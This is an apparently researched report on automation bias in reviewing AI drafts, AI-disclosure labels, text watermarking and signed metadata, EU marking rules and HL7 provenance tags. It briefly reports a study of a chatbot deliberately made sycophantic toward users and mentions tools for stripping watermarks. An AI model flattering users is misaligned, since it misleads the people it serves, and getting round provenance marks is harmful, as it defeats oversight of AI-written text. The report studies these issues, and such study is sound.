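In a randomised experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Some workers only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it. Those who also had to correct wrong figures accepted more of them. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

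This experiment changed how much effort it took to fix errors, not to find them, and the participants weren't professionals. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) deals more directly with finding errors. An AI system's explanation of its answer reduces over-reliance if checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Otherwise, the explanation can make over-reliance worse.

When faulty drafts are rare, reviewers get less return on their effort and also pay less attention. After a long run of good drafts, they expect the next one to be good too and are less likely to notice if it isn't. Biro and colleagues think this may have happened to the physicians in their study, since 14 of the 18 drafts were fine, but they didn't test this by varying the number of faulty drafts. Dratsch and colleagues gave every radiologist ten correct suggestions first to build trust, so they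 can't say how much this contributed to missed errors.

The better evidence comes from older research on automation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Better AI could therefore make reviewers worse at catching errors and still be safer overall. Suppose a new model reduces faulty drafts of patient messages from 10 in 100 to 2, while reviewers go from catching half of them to a quarter. The number of faulty messages that patients receive would still fall from 5 in 100 to 1.5.

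Anchoring means giving too much weight to whatever answer comes first. A draft offers an interpretation before the reader has formed one, so the reader approaches the patient's message with that interpretation in mind, and details that don't fit seem minor. Someone who has just read a sensible paragraph about stomach viruses may not ask what else could cause the child's symptoms.

*Man and machine* (2026) lists several studies that found anchoring in judges working without AI. In the aneurysm study, where readers had to look at the AI's marks first, most of the increases in suspicion involved arteries that the same reader had confidently rated as normal without the tool. Anchoring could explain this, but so could simple trust in the software. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation, which supports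 anchoring more directly.

Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent prose makes reviewers more likely to miss errors, but found no study that tested this directly. An experiment could test it by giving one group a well-written draft and another group a clumsy draft with the same error. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. At least part of the problem may therefore be how people take advice in general.

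The last explanation is that everyone involved assumes someone else is responsible for finding errors. The doctor assumes that the vendor has tested the product, the vendor relies on the doctor to review each draft, and a colleague who later reads the text relies on the doctor's signature. Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study assumed the commercial software was designed to miss very little, and worried little about what it might have missed.

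None of the experiments above tested the effect of changing who was responsible. Dratsch has suggested that making users feel accountable could reduce automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with accountability. But accountability can also give reviewers a reason to leave the software's errors in, if they expect to be blamed for overruling it. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

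### Lawyers and policy staff

There is much less evidence outside medicine. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised experiment that University of Minnesota professors ran with about 100 law students. Students who used AI to combine several legal sources into a memo did much better than those who worked without it, and they also did better on a later task where neither group could use AI.

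In the last task, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their own memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker memos often improved, but some students with stronger memos accepted changes that damaged their analysis. The time limit and the topic, an obscure area of property law, may have contributed. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the topic as new to the participants. The researchers didn't plant errors, so the experiment can't give a detection rate.

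For government work, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a field experiment on finding information in complex documents and analysing data. It recommends that staff treat AI as a tool instead of using its output verbatim, and warns against relying on it too heavily for complex analysis. The experiment measured how well people worked with AI, not whether they noticed its mistakes.

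Nobody seems to have given practising lawyers or policy advisers AI drafts with known errors and counted how many they caught. Scientific American describes a steady flow of court rulings on AI errors, which show that lawyers sometimes miss them. The rulings can't show how often, because there is no public record of the errors that lawyers fix before filing.

The explanations above aren't specific to medicine, so lawyers and policy staff probably miss errors too, though their rate could be quite different. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for it, which is quicker than working out whether a child has a stomach bug. A relevant case that the memo omits is much harder to find.

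### How far the medical figures apply to real work

The experiments by Biro, Qazi, Dratsch and Kim are small, with between 9 and 44 participants each. Their test material also contains many errors. Four of Biro's 18 drafts were faulty, as were 12 of Dratsch's 40 test suggestions and half of the recommendations in the flawed set that Qazi used. The comparable figures for real drafts are probably lower. At Mass General Brigham, 7% of messages were unsafe, and Taylor's physicians saw potential for serious harm in 5.3% of scribe drafts.

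The high error rate in these studies makes the total harm look larger than it would be in practice. But it may also raise the share of errors that reviewers catch, because people who keep finding mistakes tend to stay alert. Reviewers who see one serious error a week in their actual work could miss a larger share than the study participants did.

Written cases and simulated messages also remove information that helps reviewers. A doctor who knows the patient may notice at once that a reply makes no sense, but interruptions and a full waiting room may make errors easier to miss. Reviewers may not miss two-thirds of errors in every setting, but a text can still contain serious errors after a qualified person has looked at it.

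### Training and warnings

Training is the obvious remedy, but researchers have barely tested it. All of the physicians in Qazi's trial had taken the course, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether training reduced the harm, only that it didn't prevent it.

A later trial suggests that physicians can still improve after training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases, three of which came with flawed AI recommendations. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. Because the general accuracy figure and the ratings were shown together, the trial can't show whether the general figure would have helped by itself.

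The most encouraging evidence that training helps comes from the military. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often.

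West Point teaches cadets about working with AI, so training could explain this. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, before any advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public had also done the experiment three years earlier, in 2022. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference.

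Their experiment also included something close to a general warning. Participants sometimes read that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively, and sometimes that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases after the first description and 4.6% after the second. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often after either description (11.7% and 11.4%). These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they show that the warning made cadets more reluctant to change their answers, but not that it helped them spot bad advice.

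Personal experience of errors might work better than a warning. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across invented citations reported checking AI output more often. But they may have found the invented citations because they already checked more. Beck's online workers were better at catching errors if they were already sceptical of AI, but the experiment didn't try to make anyone more sceptical.

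To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random and give the trained and untrained groups the same mixture of sound and faulty drafts. They would also need to count the sound drafts that people needlessly changed or threw away. Doctors taught to distrust every draft would catch more errors, but they would also lose much of the time the drafts were supposed to save.

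## Does a visible label make people read an AI-written text more carefully?

A label such as "AI-generated" is a general warning about a text. It can make readers trust the text less or check it more, and studies often treat these two effects as one. A lawyer who sees the label on a memo may believe all of it a little less without reading any of the cases it cites. The lawyer then doubts the accurate statements as much as the wrong ones, and would have to check them to tell which are which.

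### Labels lower trust slightly

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) provides the most representative evidence, from a survey of a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These readers rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale, a difference of about 4% of the scale. They were also slightly less interested in the policy, but supported it just as much.

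Half of the sample had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which shrank the label's effect by 0.16 points. This implies a drop of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Some of the distrust therefore probably came from unfamiliarity, and the effect may be smaller now.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two online experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. In the first, an AI label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for a label marking the headline as false. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, whether a person or an AI system had written them. If it had made people read more critically,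 it should have had a larger effect on the false headlines. Readers can check little in a headline, though, so the result might differ for longer texts.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label did not significantly change ratings among people told that AI had only polished the style, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. It lowered ratings among people told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, by about as much as among people given no explanation. Readers who see the label without an explanation therefore seem to assume that nobody supervised the AI. They would be wrong about a clinical note that a doctor had corrected line by line, though roughly right about one that a doctor had signed without reading.

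Disclosure can also reduce trust in the person who used AI. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total. According to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. These figures can't be compared with those for headlines because they measure trust in a person or firm, not belief in a text. They show why professionals might prefer not to disclose, but trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use.

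### Do readers check more?

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments to measure both trust and checking. Forty people recruited around a research campus read short news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. After each article, they could spend a token to see its source. The results below cover the 34 people who noticed the disclosures.

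| Disclosure | Articles whose source people checked | Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | Willing to subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9.9 | 50% |
| One line | 42% | 10.2 | 44% |
| Detailed | 46% | 9.2 | 28% |

Trust in political articles hardly changed. With the one-line disclosure, people checked more sources without trusting the articles less.

The increase in checking is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone read the articles without disclosures first, so people may have used more tokens later because they were used to the system. When Prajod and colleagues asked for reasons, 22 people mentioned interest in the topic and only four mentioned the use of AI. Using a token also showed only the source's headline and the news organisation's logo, which would not reveal a mistake in the article.

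A larger experiment found that a warning can lower trust without reducing an AI system's influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI, which most participants presumably knew already, had no detectable effect on anything measured. Stronger banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people remained about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the conflict.

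The experiment can't rule out a small reduction in influence. It also tested flattery about a quarrel rather than a wrong dose in a letter, and participants had no source document to check. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a drop in reported trust as proof that a label protects anyone.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 40 people reading health information and found that their eye movements differed depending on whether the label attributed the text to a health professional or to AI. Eye movements alone don't show how carefully people read, because people may look longer at a passage when they doubt it, find it difficult or find it interesting. Only an experiment with planted errors could show that a label improves reading.

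### What people assume about texts without a label

Labelling some texts can also change how people read the rest. Altay and Gilardi describe earlier research in which labelling some false news stories as false made people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. The usual explanation for this "implied truth effect" is that readers take a missing label as a sign that the story passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

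It is less clear whether AI labels also make people more likely to believe unlabelled content. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in ratings of unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, did find the effect in a survey of 1,354 people who judged news posts with images. Labelling AI-generated images made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made images. It also made them less likely to believe false claims shown with AI-generated images, as intended, but had the same effect on true claims shown with those images.

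The difference may be that people treat an unlabelled photograph as evidence that something happened, while they see an unlabelled headline as ordinary. A clinic or law office that labels only its unreviewed drafts is closer to the photograph case, because its staff have good reason to take a missing label as evidence that someone has checked the draft.

Readers can safely infer that an unlabelled draft has been reviewed only if nearly all unreviewed drafts are labelled. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit in which researchers uploaded AI-generated content with standard signals of its origin to four social media platforms. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads. If a hospital's software labelled unreviewed drafts at the same rate, 39 of every 100 would look as if someone had approved them.

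### Professionals and the words "reviewed by"

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, reading texts they had no duty to check. Altay and Gilardi cite one exception, an older study in which Dutch journalists rated articles more favourably when the label attributed them to a human, while other Dutch readers tended to prefer the articles labelled as computer-generated. Labels may therefore affect professionals and the public in opposite directions, so results from one group may not apply to the other.

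The experiments with planted errors in the previous section offer some indirect evidence. The radiologists reading mammograms believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, and the physicians in Pakistan knew they were consulting ChatGPT. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy, though they already knew everything they could have learned from a plain AI label. Neither experiment had a comparison group that didn't know about the AI, so knowing may have helped a little.

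Some studies have also tested labels that mention a human. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when the disclosure mentioned that a person had reviewed the AI's output. Prajod's detailed disclosures also mentioned human review, and people checked sources at least as often with them as with the one-line version. But those disclosures also described what the AI had done and gave an address for reporting errors, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of mentioning review. In Shekar and colleagues' (2025) study of medical advice, quoted by Glessmer (2025), the label "doctor assisted by AI" did not significantly improve people's ratings.

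None of this work tested whether the words "reviewed by" make professionals check a text less carefully. Less careful checking is the bigger risk in a hospital or law office, because a busy colleague who sees those words has a sensible reason to skip a second check. Researchers could test this by giving three groups of clinicians the same flawed note, one with no label, one with "AI draft, not reviewed" and one with "reviewed by" and a doctor's name, then counting the errors each group caught.

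### A review statement added by software

UC San Diego Health was one of the first health systems to use a tool from Epic, its records vendor, that drafts replies to patients' messages. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 122 physicians there, 52 of whom received the drafts. To be open with patients, the health system set up a default statement telling them that software had produced part of the message and that the message "was reviewed and edited by" the doctor, whom it named.

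The study's examples show that this statement could be present before the physician had reviewed anything. One AI draft, about a patient's knee and elbow pain, already ends with it. The statement and the signature above it both contain the name of an Epic employee, presumably left over from setting up the tool. Drafts typically appeared less than a minute after the patient's message arrived, so it is very unlikely that anyone, including the employee, had read this one. Another draft, about a prescription, doesn't include the statement, but the reply the physician sent does.

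Both physicians edited their drafts. The one answering about the elbow kept only the first sentence and, instead of suggesting an X-ray or physical therapy, asked the patient to come in for an examination first. The statement was therefore true when the patient read it, but it would have looked the same if the physician had sent the draft unedited.

A statement that a doctor has reviewed the text is almost useless as evidence that they did if the software adds it by default, because it then appears even on drafts that nobody has checked. The software also writes the statement in the doctor's name. A doctor who skims the draft can easily miss it, and the patient has no way to tell that the doctor didn't write it.

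The software can safely label the draft as AI-generated by itself, and it can check whether the doctor edited the draft by comparing it with the message sent. But only the doctor can state whether they reviewed the draft. In the simulation described in the previous section, 35% to 45% of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. With San Diego's default wording, those patients would have read that a doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message, when the doctor had not edited it.

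The study's timing data don't clearly show how carefully the physicians read. With drafts available, they spent 21.8% longer reading before they started a reply, while the time they spent replying didn't change significantly. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been looking for errors, or that reading may have taken longer because they had two texts to read instead of one.

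### Should the label stay after review?

California's Assembly Bill 3030, the disclaimer law mentioned earlier, has been in force since January 2025 and takes the opposite approach from San Diego by exempting reviewed messages. According to AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), a letter or email must start with the disclaimer and include instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" it. Lawmakers added this exemption by amendment, according to the Medical Board of California (2024). The EU's labelling duty for published text has a similar exception.

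The law doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require clinics to record who did the review or when, so the only sign of the review that a patient gets is the absence of the disclaimer.

UC San Diego Health tells patients when AI was used in a message, even if a doctor has reviewed it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reports that members of the health system's AI committee debated whether disclosure was necessary, since clinicians already use other shortcuts and mentioning AI might worry patients. They decided that patients might notice when a reply didn't sound like their doctor, and kept disclosure as standard practice. Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025), in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications*, note that hundreds of other institutions have adopted the same tool without clear guidelines on telling patients.

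| What happened | What the patient sees if the label disappears after review | What the patient sees under San Diego's practice |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor wrote the message | No label | No label |
| AI drafted it and a doctor corrected it carefully | No label | "Reviewed and edited by" the doctor |
| AI drafted it and a doctor clicked "send" without reading | No label, if the clinic counts the click as a review | "Reviewed and edited by" the doctor |

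Neither practice lets a patient tell whether the doctor reviewed the message carefully or just clicked to approve it. San Diego's at least keeps a record of AI involvement, so if a patient later finds a mistake, the patient and the next doctor know that an AI system may have introduced it. A permanent label also protects the doctor from later being found to have used AI without disclosing it, which reduced trust more than disclosure did in Schilke and Reimann's experiments.

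Removing the label after review gives clinicians a reason to review messages, and it avoids lowering patients' satisfaction with messages that have been checked well. In a study covered by Medical Economics' *Patients prefer AI-generated portal messages — until they learn the source* (2025), patients preferred the AI-written messages, but were slightly less satisfied when a disclosure mentioned AI. However, the rule relies on the clinic to judge its own reviews, so a clinic can remove the label from a message nobody has read.

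A better label would state separately that AI drafted the text and whether anyone has reviewed it. The first note would be permanent. The second would start as "not yet reviewed" and change only when a named person confirmed that they had checked the text. That person could still confirm carelessly, as with any signature, but the text would not be marked as reviewed without someone's confirmation.

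### When every text carries a label

The main problem with a permanent label is habituation, where people respond less and less to a warning they see repeatedly. Most AI drafts are safe to send, so a reader who carefully checks every labelled one will usually find nothing dangerous, and will soon stop noticing the label.

There is little direct evidence on habituation to AI labels, because most of these experiments showed people only one or a few labelled texts in a single sitting. The closest evidence comes from Prajod and colleagues, who told participants to read the disclosure at the top of each article. Even though the experiment took only about an hour, six of the 40 said afterwards that they had missed the disclosure or not read it in at least one session. The analysis excludes these six, so the reported effects apply only to people who noticed the disclosures. In the interviews, six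 participants said that people would probably skip the detailed disclosure, and some compared it to the cookie notices that people accept without reading.

These findings suggest that people overlook labels, but they don't measure a decline over time. They also suggest that a longer label could be less effective in daily use, even though 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed version. As a compromise, participants proposed a short line that readers can click for more detail.

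Habituation is also the best argument for removing a warning after review. If doctors review 95 of every 100 drafts, only five still carry the warning, and a colleague who sees it has good reason to check the text. A clinic could get much of this benefit and still show that AI wrote a draft by printing a permanent note in small type and reserving a prominent warning for unreviewed text.

Nobody yet knows how long such a warning would keep working. A trial would have to give the same clinicians labelled drafts for several months, plant errors at the beginning and the end, and include a group that worked without labels. Without that group, a fall in errors caught could simply mean that the clinicians had come to trust the tool.

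## Can a watermark show whether a text has been reviewed?

A watermark is in the choice of words, so it is harder to lose than a label, which someone can delete or leave out when copying the text. But the model adds the watermark while writing, before anyone could have reviewed the text. If a reader then checks the text and changes nothing, the watermark is the same as if nobody had checked it.

### How the "green list" scheme works

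A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary (typically 50,000 or more) as a possible continuation, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, add three steps before the pick:

1. The software puts the previous token through a hash function, a formula whose result looks random but is always the same for the same token.
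2. It uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The split changes from one position to the next.
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.

Suppose a model has written "The patient reports", and "mild" and "slight" are about equally likely to come next. If "slight" is green and "mild" is red, the bonus makes "slight" more likely, and no reader would notice. After "Barack", "Obama" is already so likely that the bonus makes almost no difference.

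The detector doesn't need the model. Anyone who knows the hash function and the rule for drawing the lists can go through a finished text, recreate the green list at each position and count how many tokens are on it. Someone writing without knowledge of the lists will hit green tokens only by chance. The detector then calculates a score:

z = (s − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here T is the number of tokens, s is the number on the green list, and g is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation, or the typical size of chance variation. If the detector reports a watermark only when z is above 4, it will wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human texts. Researchers still use this test, for example in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026).

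If a draft has 200 tokens and the lists are of equal size, g is 0.5 and chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the draft has 130 green tokens, z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2, and the detector reports a watermark.

The mark can be much stronger than this. In one of Kirchenbauer's experiments, watermarked 200-token news passages had an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of those it missed were predictable text, including some that the model had reproduced from human writing in its training data.

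### What reading and rewriting do to the score

If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens with their own words, about 65 of the 100 remaining tokens are green, as are about 50 of the 100 new ones. The total is then about 115 and the score falls to about 2.1, which is too low for the detector to report a watermark.

| What happened | Did anyone check the facts? | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
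| Nobody opened the draft | No | 130 | 4.2 |
| A doctor checked every line against the recording and found nothing to change | Yes | 130 | 4.2 |
| A secretary rewrote half of the draft for style | No | about 115 | 2.1 |
| A doctor checked the draft and rewrote half of it | Yes | about 115 | 2.1 |
| A doctor typed the note from memory, without AI | No | about 100 | 0 |

The watermark score depends on how many words someone replaced, so it can't show whether anyone checked the text. Correcting a wrong dose, for example, might lower the score from 4.2 to just 4.0 or so, because replacing one token can affect only that token and the next one, whose green list depends on it.

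The watermark is therefore a rougher measure of editing than the edit counts in Taylor's study of scribe notes, and it has the same weakness. A clinic that still has the original draft can count the changes directly instead of estimating them from a watermark.

A low score is also ambiguous. If 65% of the tokens are green, a 100-token reply to a patient scores 3.0, a 200-token note 4.2 and a 400-token letter 6.0, so short texts can escape detection even if nobody has edited them. Predictable wording also lowers the score. A note full of drug names, doses and standard phrases leaves the model fewer choices of words, and if only 57.5% of its 200 tokens are green, it scores 2.1, the same as the half-rewritten draft.

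### Watermarks in use

SynthID-Text, developed by Google DeepMind, chooses each token by a tournament instead of a bonus. The model draws several candidate tokens from its own probabilities. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher hash-based score advances, until one is left. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether they are higher than chance would produce.

Information Age reports that Google uses SynthID on most of its AI-generated text and that the watermark in Anthropic's Claude models is a version of it. Anthropic says that Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 support marking from the start, and that it is adding support to older ones. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that users see no label and can't turn the watermark off. The watermark contains no information about the customer, the prompt or the conversation, according to InfoQ (2026).

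OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that the company will watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, while developers who build on its models have to opt in. Many tools used in clinics and law offices presumably run on another company's model, so their drafts may have no watermark even if that company's own chatbot adds one.

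### Does a watermark make clinical text worse?

A watermark changes which words a model picks, and in medicine one wrong word can change the meaning. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 openly available models on medical exam questions, with and without five kinds of watermark, including the green list and SynthID. For the detailed comparison, each watermark was set just strong enough for the detector to catch at least 99% of marked answers while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. An AI judge then looked for errors in the explanations. A physician annotated 650 of the outputs and agreed with the AI judge well on invented terms and moderately on misused ones.

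Most models chose the right answer about as often with a watermark as without, but many of the explanations got worse. With SynthID, Phi-4-14B, one of the most affected models, lost only 3.2 percentage points of accuracy, but the share of its answers that were correct with a flawed explanation rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Watermarked text in the study included "plutonium channels" for potassium channels and "pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole. A tired doctor could easily miss the wrong drug name, though any doctor would notice "plutonium".

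These results are close to worst cases. The Phi-4 result comes from a setting of SynthID that distorts the model's probabilities. SynthID can also run with two candidates in each match, which preserves the probabilities on average across all possible secret keys. DipMark, which is also designed to preserve the probabilities, did the least damage. Llama 3.1 70B, a large general-purpose model, was stable under all five watermarks at the strength used for the comparison, while small models and models specialised for medicine were affected most.

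Much of the damage also came from making the watermark strong enough for near-perfect detection. SynthID text was as good as unmarked text until the detector could catch about 90% of answers. For models that reason at length before answering, Rieff and colleagues found that marking only the final answer avoided the damage, though they tested this only with the green list.

An earlier study, *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (2025), also found that watermarks damaged the factual accuracy of medical text, often more than its coherence. Rieff and colleagues consider the study's findings unreliable, partly because it cut answers off at 25 tokens. In *The Watermarking Era*, however, Uuk (2026) reports that experts reject claims that watermarking degrades AI writing. Both views could be right, because a prescription often allows only one word where an essay would usually allow several.

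Rieff's study did not include clinical notes or the large commercial models. Watermarking may be safer for an AI scribe than for a model answering exam questions, because the transcript already contains the drug's name and the model should be nearly certain of it. But that certainty also leaves fewer places for the watermark, so the notes it is least likely to damage are probably the hardest to detect. A clinic could reasonably ask its vendor for error rates measured with the watermark switched on.

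### Signed metadata

Unlike a watermark, signed metadata doesn't affect the wording. The software adds a short record to a Word document or PDF, such as a note that an AI system generated the content at a certain time. It then calculates a hash of the record and the content together and signs the hash with a private key that only the provider should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

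A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signed record can still be false. For example, if a template writes "reviewed by" into the metadata before anyone has read the draft, the signature will be valid.

A signature check can pass a draft that nobody has opened and fail one that a doctor has corrected. Once the doctor changes a word and saves the file, the old signature no longer matches the text, and the check fails unless the software signs the new version.

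Pasted text loses its metadata because copying takes only the characters. This is a problem for clinics that copy scribe notes into the record by hand. A watermark survives copying because it is in the words, but it can hold much less information than metadata.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make the mark detectable. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law that came into force on 27 July gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

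The duty to visibly label published text has an exception for text a person has reviewed, but the duty to add a machine-readable mark does not. A provider must therefore mark a draft whether or not a person will later check it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, AI-generated summaries need a mark, but transcripts, translations and grammar corrections don't. An AI scribe's transcript is therefore exempt, but the note it writes from the transcript presumably isn't. The rule also doesn't cover software used internally to extract data from studies into a table without summarising them. A narrow exemption covers strictly technical output that stays inside an organisation, so a letter to a patient or a memo to a client wouldn't qualify.

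Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission published it on 10 June 2026, and signing is voluntary. Section 1 of the Code covers marking:

- Text in a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or Word document, needs two layers, signed metadata and a watermark.
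- Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, needs only a watermark, because it can't hold metadata.
- Text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need a watermark, because current methods can't mark it with even basic reliability.

In English, 200 tokens is roughly 150 words, about the length of the family doctor's note in this report's first example. Some scribe notes will therefore be long enough to need a watermark, but others, along with many replies to patients, will be too short.

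The Code also encourages providers to record the name of the AI system, the company, the time and the model version, but none of the fields it suggests covers whether anyone reviewed the text. The Commission's guidelines tell providers not to process information about a text's creator for marking, so a provider's mark is unlikely to contain a reviewer's name.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed Section 1, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Corti, a Danish company that makes AI for healthcare. Epic, whose software drafts the patient messages at UC San Diego Health, is not on the list. Companies that haven't signed still have to obey the law, but need another way to show that they do.

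Most readers can't check for a text watermark themselves. The Code normally requires providers to give the public free access to their detectors, but it lets them limit detectors for free-form text to verified experts, because the results can mislead. Anthropic offers access on request, and OpenAI is giving access to researchers first. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Until then, someone who doesn't know which model wrote a text may have to try each company's detector.

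### Finding undeclared AI use

Watermarks are more useful for audits. A hospital might forbid staff to write patient letters with public chatbots, or a ministry might require its consultants to declare any use of AI. The organisation's own logs can only show how people used the tools it supplies, but a watermark can provide evidence that they used other tools.

A watermark's main advantage over software that judges writing style is its low rate of false alarms. *Who Wrote This?* gives the example of an imaginary detector that catches 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all texts are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are, the figure drops to about 16%, because false alarms from the many human texts far outnumber correct flags from the few AI texts.

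Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 documents for a watermark, and AI wrote 100 of them. With the threshold at 4, the detector should raise less than one false alarm among the other 9,900. Even if it found only half of the AI-written documents, almost all of its 50 or so flags would be correct. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch more rewritten drafts but also wrongly flag about 225 human-written documents.

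A correctly detected watermark doesn't always mean that AI wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Claude's watermark can appear on text that the model only proofread, formatted or translated. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the AI Act doesn't require a mark on proofread text. If a detector flagged 50 AI-written documents and 200 whose authors had only asked Claude to fix their grammar, AI would have written only a fifth of the flagged documents. An auditor should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask the author what happened, not as proof that they broke the rules.

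The absence of a watermark is much weaker evidence than its presence. An AI-written text may have no detectable watermark because it is short, predictable or heavily rewritten, or because it came from a model that doesn't add one. People can also remove watermarks deliberately, and InfoQ reports that tools for this appeared within hours of the rollout. The true number of undeclared uses is therefore at least the number of flags that hold up after questioning, and may be higher.

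Under the Code, auditors can download a signed result that identifies the text, the detector and the time of the check, which would help if an author disputed the finding. Providers must also delete the submitted text as soon as the check is done. A hospital would still need a legal basis for sending patients' letters to an outside company, unless the provider offers a detector that runs on the hospital's own computers.

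## How can a record show who wrote and who checked each passage?

A record system can store a text's status in separate fields, so a reviewer can update the status without editing the text. HL7, the standards body that defines the codes "preliminary" and "final" for test reports, proposes such fields for health data in its draft guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*.

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is HL7's format for exchanging health records between computer systems. It divides a record into small units called resources, such as a blood pressure reading or a lab report. Each resource consists of named elements. A lab report, for example, has one element for the conclusion in words and another for the same conclusion as a diagnosis code.

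### The AIAST label

The guide requires every resource that AI has influenced in any way to be labelled with the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The code goes in a field that is in the same place in all types of resource, so software can find AI-influenced data without first checking the resource's type.

A label on a whole resource doesn't show how much of it came from AI, because a single AI-written element is enough to require the label. Software can also label individual elements to show which ones involved AI. In one of HL7's examples, a lab report has labels on its conclusion and on the matching diagnosis code, so a reader can see that AI was involved in the diagnosis.

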